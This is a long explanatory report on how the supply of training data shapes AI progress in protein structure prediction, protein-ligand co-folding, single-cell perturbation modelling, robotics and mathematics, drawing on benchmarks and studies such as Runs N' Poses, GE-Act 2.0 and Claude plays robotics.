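To learn what genes do in a living cell, experimenters use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch a gene off or turn it up, which they call a perturbation, and then measure the activity of thousands of other genes. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* uses two large screens, which cover 1,543 perturbations in one cell line and 1,092 in another, with over 170,000 cells in each. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so even a large screen covers less than a tenth of them in one kind of cell. Experimenters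 have tried almost none of the around 200 million possible pairs of genes.

### How AlphaFold 2 managed with few structures

AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a blind prediction contest, in 2020, and for many proteins its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Much of the information missing from the structures came from evolution. Different species have related versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a mutation in one may weaken the protein, and a matching mutation in the other can repair the damage. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of related sequences, which suggests they are close in space even if they are far apart along the chain.

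For each protein, AlphaFold 2 takes as input a set of related sequences from the databases, lined up position by position. Its developers reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that accuracy fell substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than about 100 brought only small gains.

The design of AlphaFold 2 also reduced its need for examples. A protein has the same structure whichever way it faces, and a network without this fact built in would have to learn it from many rotated copies. AlphaFold 2 builds the final structure using calculations that give the same result however the protein is turned. Another part of the network processes amino acids in groups of three, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

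The developers used an early version of the model to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences. They kept the confident predictions and trained a new model from scratch on a mixture of these and measured structures.

Whether AlphaFold 2 fits the data-availability model depends on counting protein sequences as well as structures. Structures alone were scarce, which would make AlphaFold 2 look like a counterexample. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) point out that AlphaFold 2 works even on difficult proteins with no similar structure in the archive, but does worse on "orphan" proteins, which lack the evolutionary information that related sequences provide. For a given protein, then, the supply of related sequences could matter more than the supply of related structures.

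The supply of data explains the timing less well. The first AlphaFold had access to nearly as many structures when it entered the same contest in 2018, but it was far less accurate on the hardest proteins. Most of the improvement over the next two years must have come from better use of the data.

*Calpha* (2026) estimates how much it helps to have a relative of the test protein in the training data. It describes a system that predicts structures using Qwen, a general-purpose language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a random chain scores about 0.14, one version averaged 0.845 on 200 proteins but only 0.631 on the 16 without a detectable relative in the training data, which is a small sample. Copying the structure of the nearest training protein scored almost the same as the system on all 200, at 0.844. On another set of 334 proteins, the average fell only from 0.744 overall to 0.717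 for the 128 without a relative, but the developers had used that set to guide their work, which may have inflated the scores.

### Small molecules in unfamiliar positions

AlphaFold 3 (2024) and its imitators predict the structure of a protein together with other molecules, including ligands. Evolutionary data help much less with ligands, because a newly synthesized drug candidate has no evolutionary history and sequence databases contain no record of how it binds. The models have to learn this mainly from measured complexes, so ligands are a good test of how models perform without the additional sequence data behind AlphaFold 2's success.

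Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 complexes released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for four leading models. They compared each complex with the most similar one in the training data, scoring similarity from 0 to 100 by multiplying a measure of how well the binding pockets matched by a measure of how much the ligands overlapped in shape and chemistry. A prediction succeeded if it placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its measured position, using a kind of average over its atoms, and also reproduced its contacts with the protein accurately. Two ångströms is slightly more than the length of a typical bond between carbon atoms.

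All four models did worse as similarity fell. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop in accuracy for seven models, using the chemical similarity between each ligand and those in the training data. In the tenth of cases with the ligands most similar to those in the training data, the models' top predictions were correct 80.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 24.9 per cent in the least similar tenth.

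Škrinjar and colleagues have good evidence that the unfamiliar complexes aren't simply harder. They gave a conventional docking program, which uses physics to fit a ligand into a rigid protein, the protein's correct shape and the pocket's location, and it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. They also tried copying the ligand's position from the nearest training example, with small adjustments. On the most familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3 when they scored only the ligand's position, so a model could get many of those cases right by remembering similar ones.

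The models usually got the protein right and often found the correct pocket. Even in complexes with similarity scores of only 30 to 40, the protein shared on average more than 60 per cent of its amino acid sequence with its nearest counterpart in the training data. The usual mistake was to put the ligand in the wrong position within a familiar pocket. As the level claim predicts, models did better on ligands with more than 100 close analogues in the training data, such as molecules related to the building blocks of DNA, even when the complex as a whole was unfamiliar.

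Similarity to the training data leaves much of the variation in accuracy unexplained, though. In one complex that Broster and colleagues describe, the similarity score was only 4.6, yet every model got all 25 of its predictions right. In another, the score was 90.2 and four of six models got none right. Agreement between a model's repeated predictions was a better guide to accuracy. When one correct and one incorrect prediction were picked at random, the correct one had the higher similarity score 77 per cent of the time and the higher agreement 87 per cent of the time. Broster and colleagues suggest that the models may learn patterns that human measures of similarity miss, in which case the effect of familiarity could be larger than it appears.

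Studies also differ on whether the protein or the ligand needs to resemble those in the training data. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested models on 489 complexes of one viral protein with ligands unlike those in training. Three models put the ligand in the right area 90 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a docking program. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that the accuracy of binding-strength predictions depended on how well the training data covered the protein's family, but not on how closely the ligand resembled those in training.

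These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure different things. Placing a ligand in the right area of a pocket takes much less precision than predicting its exact position, and a model can estimate binding strength from what usually binds to a family of proteins. Accuracy on exact positions seems to depend more on whether the training data included a similar ligand bound in a similar way.

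### More structures, synthetic structures and a secret recipe

If scarce data cause the problem, adding data should help. Boltz-2 was trained on structures released up to June 2023, including more than 25,000 entries that its predecessor, Boltz-1, lacked. Škrinjar and colleagues compared the two models on complexes released after that date. The added data made more of the test complexes familiar, but Boltz-2 was no better than Boltz-1 on those that remained unfamiliar. A larger archive can therefore raise the average score without making a model better at predicting how unfamiliar molecules bind. Such progress would follow the supply of data closely, but it would be slow, because each new kind of complex would need its own experiments.

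Newer open models have improved little on the complexes least like their training data. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) reports success rates of 28.9 per cent for AlphaFold 3, 27.8 per cent for ESMFold2, 21.1 per cent for Protenix and 15.6 per cent for OpenDDE. Combining the internal representations of several models raised Protenix to 25.6 per cent and ESMFold2 to 28.9 per cent, no higher than AlphaFold 3 alone. Small differences mean little because there are so few cases. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the benchmark, has only 76 complexes in the least similar group, so each one changes the success rate by 1.3 percentage points.

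Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company spun out of Google DeepMind, announced that its IsoDDE system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the complexes least similar to the training data. Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives the figures as 50 per cent for IsoDDE and 23.3 per cent for AlphaFold 3. This is the best evidence that a model can predict complexes very unlike its training data, but the company has not disclosed how IsoDDE does so.

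Outside scientists disagree about whether private data explain the gain. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals notes that Isomorphic had sought drug companies' unpublished structures, so nobody outside can tell how much these contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that proprietary data were essential, because his own team is making gains with public data. Isomorphic says its data strategy includes public, synthetic and licensed data. The result is hard to use as evidence for or against the data-availability model until someone reproduces it with known data.

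Experiments on Pearl, a model from Genesis Molecular AI, are more informative because its developers deliberately varied the training data. In *Pearl*, Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025) used physics-based methods to generate 582,065 protein-ligand complexes from 910 proteins, an average of 640 ligands per protein. They trained a small version of Pearl on mixtures of measured and synthetic complexes and tested it on a fixed set of held-out cases. Its success rate rose with each increase in the synthetic share.

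The full Pearl model, trained on a larger synthetic dataset, also did well on complexes from the company's own drug programmes, which were chemically unlike the public data. It succeeded 62.0 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Boltz-1x, the best open model with comparable training data. These figures count the best of five predictions and require a physically possible structure. Part of Pearl's advantage may come from its architecture, which has rotational symmetry built in. Synthetic data did not solve the problem, however. Dobles and colleagues found that Pearl still lost accuracy on unfamiliar cases and sometimes put a ligand in a pocket that was common in the training data instead of the correct one. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, draws the same conclusion from the results of Pearl and OpenFold3.

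Laboratories are also producing new measurements specifically to train AI. OpenBind, a consortium based around a British X-ray facility, released its first dataset in May 2026. According to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026), it covers 699 compounds bound to one viral protein, with binding strengths for 601 of them. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reports that OpenBind hopes other facilities will join and eventually help it solve half a million structures, about 27 times the 18,160 entries in the curated binding collection. If the Boltz-2 result is a guide, though, the variety of the new structures will matter more than their number, and data on hundreds of compounds bound to one protein will mostly improve predictions for that protein.

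### Cells and the problem of the simple average

Deep learning has a weaker record on cells. Several groups have built "foundation models" by pretraining on the gene activity of tens of millions of cells, much as developers pretrain language models on text. In principle, such a model should learn how genes affect one another and predict what happens when an experimenter switches one off.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models, and none beat the simple baselines. For pairs of genes, one baseline just added the effects of perturbing each gene alone, on a logarithmic scale. If perturbing one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and perturbing another triples it, this baseline predicts that perturbing both will multiply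 it by six. It cannot predict any interaction between the two genes, which is the interesting part of the problem.

*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reports that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep learning models at predicting the effects of genetic perturbations. *Systema* compared three established models with simple averages on ten datasets, and the averages did about as well.

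*Systema* also helps explain why averages are hard to beat. Many perturbations affect cells in similar ways, for instance by stressing them. A method that predicts this shared response every time will score well on common metrics, even with no information about any particular gene. Most genes also barely change in a typical experiment, so a prediction close to "no change" has a small average error. For both reasons, a useless model can score about as well as a good one.

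Defenders of deep learning have focused on this weakness. One reply is *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, where a well-calibrated metric is one that clearly separates a nearly perfect prediction from an uninformative one. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026), a hackathon paper, found that changing the metric reversed the ranking of models that predict responses to unfamiliar drugs. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that the question is still open. Beating an uninformative baseline is also a weak test, and *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a method without a neural network was competitive with deep models on four datasets.

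The data are also noisy. The larger of the two screens used for GEARS has only about 110 cells per perturbation, and single-cell measurements miss many active genes. This noise can hide small effects, and then no metric can show whether a model predicted them.

Larger datasets have brought some improvement. Adduri and colleagues at the Arc Institute trained a model, State, on more than 100 million perturbed cells. In *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State* (2025), they report that on large datasets it was over 30 per cent better at distinguishing the effects of different perturbations. This is consistent with the view that progress follows the supply of data, though State also had a new design.

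The Arc Institute also runs the Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual competition. *PRiMeFlow* (2026) describes the first, held in 2025, which used 300 perturbations in one line of human stem cells. Entrants could train on 150 of them, and the organizers kept 100 for the final test. More than 1,200 teams took part. The competition began with three metrics, but the organizers later added a separate leaderboard that used seven, which suggests that they too were unsure what counts as a good prediction.

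A later version, described in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), tests unfamiliar cases much more strictly. Its six cell lines are all far from public data, and entrants never see a perturbed cell from any of them. *VCBench* (2026), another benchmark, points out that a held-out cell line may still resemble one in the training data, and measures that resemblance using unperturbed cells. Cell biology is thus getting the kind of test that Runs N' Poses provides for ligands.

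### Whether unlabelled data are enough

Biologists have far more data on protein sequences and unperturbed cells than measurements of what those proteins and cells do. If models could learn function from this unlabelled data alone, the shortage of experiments would matter much less.

For cells, the evidence is discouraging. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested a simple linear model that predicts the effects of perturbing genes, using descriptions of each gene learned either from a large atlas of unperturbed cells or from a perturbation screen in a different cell line. Descriptions from the atlas were only slightly better than random ones. Those from the screen clearly improved the predictions, even though the screen contained far less data.

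The evidence from protein models is more mixed. In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023) trained a series of models called ESM-2 to fill in hidden amino acids, using sequences alone. As the models grew from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, their predictions of structure improved, but their predictions of function did not improve as much. On ProteinGym, a collection of over 200 experiments that measure the effects of mutations, the version with 650 million parameters has an average rank correlation of 0.41 with the measured effects, and the largest version 0.40.

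Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *Feature Reuse and Scaling* that pretrained protein models beat simpler descriptions of a sequence on almost every task tested, but that further pretraining brought no improvement on most tasks. A likely reason is that sequences record which proteins survived and how many relatives they left, and this depends only partly on how well a protein performs the function an experimenter measures. A larger model can therefore predict sequences better by learning more about ancestry, without predicting function any better.

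Unlabelled data can still be necessary. For safety reasons, Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025) that the model predicted those genomes poorly and could barely predict the effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses, despite training on trillions of letters of DNA from other organisms.

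AI agents can also search sequence databases directly, without training on them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. The enzymes' function was still unknown in early October, and determining it will probably take laboratory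 experiments.

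## Robotics: experiments that vary the hours of training data

Robotics has very little natural data, because hardly anyone had a reason to record a robot's motor commands before they were useful for training AI. Developers have to make their own data, so they can choose how much to use. In 2026, several teams trained robot models on different amounts of data, and those trained on more succeeded more often. But robots still fail at most household tasks and are reliable mainly in places that people have arranged to suit them.

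### The 100,000-year gap

In August 2025, Goldberg compared about 100,000 years' worth of text and images with about one year of robot data. He does not give a token count, but the order of magnitude can be checked against the training data of two language models. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, and an adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so reading the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage would take about 35,000 years without a break. Qwen 3 trained on roughly six times as many tokens, which would take about 210,000 years. Goldberg's figure, which also covers images, lies between the two.

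The figure of one year for robots is out of date, though by how much depends on what counts as robot data. The most direct kind comes from robots that people steer by remote control. Each recording combines video with the exact position of every motor, so a model can learn from it without any conversion. Collecting it is slow because every hour of data occupies a robot and an operator. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, describes a much larger collection, with 32,000 hours of recordings that include motor commands. Some of these recordings show failed attempts and robots' own work after deployment.

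Handheld grippers are a cheaper source of training data. A person picks things up with a device shaped like a robot's gripper while sensors record its path. This doesn't require a robot, so people can collect data in homes, shops and offices, but the model must later learn to make the same movements with a robot's arm. Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of data this way for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

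Developers can also film people using their bare hands. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of video, mostly from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated the position of the wrist and fingers in each frame and converted it into joint angles for a robot hand. Pretraining on these estimates helped, even though they are noisy. Goldberg had doubted that video would be much use, because nobody can recover precise three-dimensional motion from ordinary footage.

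| Collection | Kind of data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest set of remote-control recordings known to Goldberg in 2025 | Robots steered by people | about 8,800 | 1 |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | Recordings with motor commands | 32,000 | 3.7 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Handheld grippers | over 100,000 | over 11 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Video of people's hands | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| Ambi Robotics | Package-sorting machines | about 193,000 | 22 |

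Including handheld grippers shrinks the gap from 100,000:1 to about 9,000:1. Counting only AgiBot's recordings makes it about 27,000:1. Ambi's collection is the largest, but it covers only one job.

Goldberg remarked that, at the current rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would take another 100,000 years. The rate has already changed, and about four more tenfold increases would make Xiaomi's collection as large as the text and images. But each increase would take ten times as much collecting as the last, and Goldberg proposes to avoid paying for most of it. He wants companies to combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as motion planning, so that robots can start earning money in narrow jobs and record data as they work. Ambi's sorting machines did this, and the company used the recordings to help its robots learn the very different skill of stacking packages.

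Robots may also need much less data than language models. Xiaomi built its model on Qwen3-VL, which had already learned from images and text, so the model did not have to learn from robot data what a shoe looks like. Xiaomi's final training stage uses mostly robot recordings, with some gripper data. With that stage alone, the model succeeded in 26 per cent of trials. When Xiaomi pretrained it on 20,000 hours of gripper data before the final stage, it succeeded in 75 per cent. Text, images and the final stage therefore supplied some of what the robot needed, but adding more recordings of movement still improved its performance greatly.

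### Success rates with more hours of data

AgiBot ran the broadest of these experiments, training four versions of its model on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. It tested them on 100 short tasks, such as pouring, stacking and wiping, with ten trials per task, using objects, backgrounds and lighting absent from training. The success rates were 17.1, 22.6, 27.3 and 44.1 per cent.

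A hundred times as much data therefore added 27 percentage points, which averaged 13.5 for each tenfold increase. The rate was about 8 points per tenfold increase up to 5,000 hours and about 22 after that. But even the "300-hour" model had learned from more than 300 hours, because all four versions started with the same two pretrained parts, one trained on 39,000 hours of video and the other on the 32,000 hours of recordings. AgiBot also did not give the four versions equal computation, so longer training may explain some of the improvement.

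The same models controlled a second robot, which contributed less than 2 per cent of the data in this final stage. Its success rate rose from 13.4 to 31.1 per cent. The largest model flipped objects with this robot in 20 per cent of trials, although the training data included only 1.2 hours of the robot doing so. The model probably learned much of the skill from recordings of other robots.

AgiBot also compared skills within the largest model, much as the frequency studies compared facts and concepts. Wiping had 824 hours of data and a success rate of 77 per cent. Sweeping, a similar motion, had 65 hours and a success rate of 3 per cent. Across 19 groups of skills, the correlation between the logarithm of hours and the log-odds of success was 0.80. On the fitted line, skills with ten times as many hours have about seven times the odds of success.

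That relationship is much steeper than the one AgiBot found when it varied the total amount of data, where each tenfold increase roughly doubled the odds. The shared pretrained parts may have narrowed the differences between the four versions, which would make extra data look less useful than it is. Or people may have recorded more of the skills that are easy for robots, in which case the comparison between skills exaggerates the effect of data. Results on rare instructions also reflect both how common and how difficult the instructions were. Ordering phrases such as "the second from the left" made up only 0.13 per cent of the robot's training instructions, and it seldom reached the right object when given one. But it reached the right object 90 per cent of the time when the instruction described a shape, although shapes appeared in only 0.67 per cent of instructions.

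Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, then fine-tuned each one on recordings of a robot doing the test tasks, usually 100 per task. The five tasks, which included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe, required nimble fingers. As the hours of video increased, the average completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. This score gives partial credit, so a robot that picks up the syringe, aims it correctly and draws the liquid gets 0.4 even if it completes no further steps.

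A small amount of matched data made the video more useful. Zheng and colleagues added 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from robots doing similar tasks in the same setting. After this extra training stage, the model learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with an average score of 0.88. Models trained without the large collection of video, or without the matched data, failed.

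Xiaomi varied the amount of handheld-gripper data in training, but lacked the computing power to use more than about 20,000 of its 100,000 hours. It tested the models on four household jobs, including putting away shoes, in homes and with objects that they had not seen. The success rate was 53 per cent after 2,500 hours of gripper data, about 69 per cent after 10,000 and 75 per cent after 20,000. Xiaomi describes data as the main bottleneck, because model size had a smaller effect on how accurately the model predicted movements. In the tests on real robots, however, going from 2.6 billion to 5.1 billion parameters raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 points for doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours.

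*UniWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of both robot data and human video. On a simulated test with randomized scenes, success rose from 35 to 67 per cent as robot data increased from 250 to 5,000 hours. Adding an equal amount of human video made results worse when there was little robot data, and began to help only at about 1,000 hours. At 5,000 hours, it raised success by 4.8 percentage points. Doubling the robot data instead would have added about 7 points if the trend had continued, so an hour of human video probably helped somewhat less than an hour of robot data.

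| Experiment | What varied | Range in hours | Result | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GE-Act 2.0*, main robot | Mixed data, mostly from real robots | 300 to 30,000 | 17.1 to 44.1% success | 13.5 |
| *GE-Act 2.0*, second robot | The same data | 300 to 30,000 | 13.4 to 31.1% success | 9 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Human video | 1,000 to 20,000 | 0.30 to 0.71 completion | 32 |
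| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Handheld grippers | 2,500 to 20,000 | 53 to 75% success | 24 |
| *UniWAM* | Robot recordings | 250 to 5,000 | 35 to 67% success | 25 |

These gains cannot be averaged into a general law for robots because the experiments differ. Partial credit rises sooner than complete success. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the test tasks, while AgiBot gave its models no practice on them. A set of 100 tasks that includes zipping a bag is harder than four jobs that appeared in training. Chen and colleagues measured their gain only in simulation. A model that already succeeds 75 per cent of the time also has less room to improve. A higher number in the table is therefore not evidence that human video trains robots better than robot recordings do.

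The trends also cannot continue far beyond the data. *EgoScale* and *UniWAM* both fit formulas in which the error in predicted movements falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in hours. The *UniWAM* formula reaches zero error at about 41,000 hours, only four times the total used, so the curve must start to flatten before then. The *EgoScale* formula is 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D), where D is the number of hours. As printed, it gives a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible. It would give sensible values with a base-10 logarithm.

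Extrapolations from AgiBot's results depend heavily on which points are chosen. If success kept rising at the average rate, its main robot would need about 40,000 years of data to succeed 99 per cent of the time on the same 100 tasks. At the faster rate seen after 5,000 hours, it would need about 1,200 years. These figures are not forecasts, because success cannot rise in a straight line all the way to 100 per cent and better methods would change the slope. Four measurements are too few to tell whether robots need anything like the 100,000 years in Goldberg's comparison.

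### Tasks that need precision

Extra training data can help less when a task leaves little room for error. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained over 100 models in simulation on tasks such as putting a square peg into a square hole, varying the number of demonstrations and the clearance between the peg and the hole. The trend they fitted to the results implies that ten times as many demonstrations would cut failures by 81 per cent with 10 millimetres of clearance, but by only 35 per cent with 4 millimetres.

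They propose a formula for the number of demonstrations, N, needed to reach a chosen success rate:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the clearance, c is the smallest clearance the system can handle, and m and n are constants for a given task and success rate. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without bound, so the amount of data needed rises faster than exponentially. For the peg task, Xu and colleagues estimated c at 2.35 millimetres.

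Better equipment lowered the limit. Without a camera on the robot's wrist, c rose to 3.85 millimetres. Changing the demonstrations also had a large effect. The original demonstrations came from a cautious program that lined the peg up twice more at the entrance to the hole. It succeeded about 98 per cent of the time with 5 millimetres of clearance, but the stage of the manoeuvre was hard for a model to identify from the camera images alone. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a program that pushed the peg straight in. The new program succeeded only about half the time, but they kept only the successful attempts, and c fell to 1.27 millimetres.

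This qualifies the data-availability model, because hours of data predict performance only for a given set of sensors and style of demonstration. The study is limited because it tested no physical robots and trained only one model for each combination of clearance and amount of data.

### Why simulation works better for walking than for handling objects

A simulator can produce practice much faster than a real robot can. *Part II* of an online survey of humanoid robotics reports that MuJoCo Playground, a Google DeepMind simulator, runs at about 200,000 steps a second on one chip. If each step represents a fiftieth of a second, the chip generates a year of practice in a little over two hours.

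Simulation largely solves the shortage of data for walking. A developer can write a formula that rewards forward movement and penalizes falls, then use RL to train a controller without recording anyone walking. The survey reports that training takes about ten minutes on four of Google's chips. A simulated floor is never quite like a real one, but a walking robot touches the ground at only a few points and can correct a small error with its next step. Developers also randomly vary the friction and the robot's weight during training, so the controller learns to cope with a range of conditions that usually includes the real ones.

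Handling objects is much harder to simulate. Goldberg explains that the result depends on exactly how the gripper touches the object, how the materials bend, and friction from bumps too small to see. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulated grasps can look realistic but be physically wrong, so a model trained on them may work perfectly in the simulator and fail on a real table. It is also harder to write a formula for how neatly a shirt is folded than for how fast a robot walks.

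Simulation can still help robots learn to handle objects. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) describes more than 10,000 hours of synthetic data covering over 200 tasks. Models trained on this data worked on physical robots without further training, and its developers conclude that it can replace real data "under controlled conditions". But AgiBot, which published this dataset, trained its own *GE-Act 2.0* mostly on real-world data and describes the gap between simulators and reality as substantial. For now, simulation seems to supplement real-world recordings for handling objects, whereas it can replace them for walking.

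### Language models as robot controllers

A language model learns from text and images that a plate can go on a stove. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this knowledge helps a model get a robot to move the plate. The study connected 12 general-purpose models from five companies to several robots, nearly all simulated, and varied how much of the control other software handled.

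To control an arm directly, each model looked at an image, chose a small movement of the gripper and received a new image. The models succeeded between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the time on 40 kitchen tasks, with Claude Mythos Preview scoring highest. Newer models were better at reaching the right object and gripping it, but they rarely completed a task.

The researchers gave models a simple tool that let them move a mark across the image from the gripper's camera and ask which object lay under it and how far away that object was. On ten of the tasks, the tool raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent with no extra training. Many of the model's failures therefore came from misjudging where the gripper was, so a shortage of practice at moving an arm could not have been the only problem.

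All the models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a pretrained controller that turns images and an instruction into arm movements. They could accept, change or replace its suggestions. But every model did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the models often overruled suggestions that would have worked. The exceptions were three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed. Several models sometimes succeeded at these tasks, Mythos Preview most often. A language model can therefore help a robot controller, but mainly on tasks outside the controller's training.

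Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, but a language model needs several seconds to produce one, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while each model worked out its next command. None of the models could get a humanoid to stand up from the floor, even when allowed to write a Python program to control it or train a controller with reinforcement learning. The best Python programs kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about the full length of the test. As with Brainfuck, some models could do more by writing a program than by producing each step themselves.

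Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, has also begun to test language models on robots. It started with physical robot arms in its own laboratory and a month later added a simulated Unitree G1, the type of humanoid that Berman and colleagues used. After some practice, the models control the simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Both tests are early previews.

The results from Berman and colleagues suggest that knowledge from text and images transfers well to choosing what a robot should do but poorly to controlling its joints. The best methods for joint control still rely on robot recordings or simulated practice.

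### Expectations in 2025 and results in 2026

In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges that he thought would require new advances, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. Within months, Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, completed several of them. Operators steered a robot through each task hundreds of times, and the company trained a model on the recordings. Holson had expected the key and the peanut butter to need a sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

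Holson's mistake is good evidence that demonstrations can make up for missing sensors. But a video of a robot completing a challenge doesn't show that it can do so reliably. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), puts the average success rate on these challenges at around 52 per cent. The robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key, and the company did not show it opening an unfamiliar lock.

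Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of new data for most of the tasks, on top of its model's general training. Xiaomi reports that after fine-tuning on an average of nine hours of data per task, its model succeeded 75 per cent of the time on four new tasks, including loading laundry and refilling a printer, compared with 40 per cent for Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 model. Once a developer has a well-trained general model, teaching it another task can take days of recording instead of years. Making the skill work with other objects and in other rooms remains difficult.

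Rivière and Denain call this transfer the main bottleneck in robotics. They reviewed industrial, household and navigation tasks in February 2026 and found that companies were already using robots to deliver food, move goods around warehouses and inspect remote sites. Robots that handle objects worked mainly in warehouses, and interviews with roboticists suggested that they were more than 99 per cent reliable there. A warehouse robot may handle thousands of different items, but its surroundings stay the same and the job is simple. Robots had barely begun to assemble furniture, and they could connect cables only where the sockets were easy to reach.

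Homes are a harder test because they change constantly and have no engineers to rearrange them. Folding laundry and tidying were the most advanced household tasks in the survey, and Physical Intelligence's models could do them in unfamiliar homes. Most other chores had no convincing demonstration of transfer to new homes. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that robots failed at about 88 per cent of household tasks overall.

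This pattern only partly fits the level claim. Robotics is the weakest of the five domains in everyday use, as its small supply of data would suggest, but the most reliable robots are often not the ones with the broadest training data. Rivière and Denain found that purpose-built systems already work well for the simple jobs that companies have automated, while the general models with the most varied data attempt harder tasks and fail more often. A company can reduce the data a robot needs by controlling what the robot will encounter.

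The most impressive factory result in the survey also comes from a controlled setting. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoid robots to insert connectors into battery packs. The connectors are attached to flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle because they twist and sag. According to the company's own figures, the robots are 99 per cent reliable and as fast as people, but a battery line has far less variety than a kitchen.

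## Mathematics: a record of progress on little natural data

A computer can check many mathematical answers, so a model learning mathematics can generate far more of its own training data than one learning robotics, where researchers have to record most of the data from arms and hands at work. In 2023, the best language models did badly in mathematics contests for school students. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The amount of human-written mathematics grew only slowly between those dates, so mathematics is the strongest candidate for a domain where capability grew faster than natural data.

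### How much mathematics people have written

Mathematics makes up less than 1 per cent of Common Crawl, according to *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025). OpenWebMath, one of the public collections listed in *K2-V2* (2025), had 14.7 billion tokens when it came out in 2023. *MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gathered 279 billion tokens of mathematical web text, equal to about 5 per cent of the text in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage.

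Much of this nineteenfold increase is text that was already online in 2023. Zhou and colleagues searched web crawls from 2014 to 2024 and recovered pages that earlier collectors had missed, often because the collectors' software skipped pages without certain formatting tags. Ordinary extraction software also tends to delete equations, which leaves a page of mathematics almost useless.

Mathematicians can also write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. These proofs are much scarcer than ordinary ones because the writer has to spell out steps that a human reader would fill in. *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 388,105 theorems, definitions and other declarations in 25 Lean projects. Mathematics papers on the main public archive contained 11.7 million theorems and similar statements, about 30 times as many.

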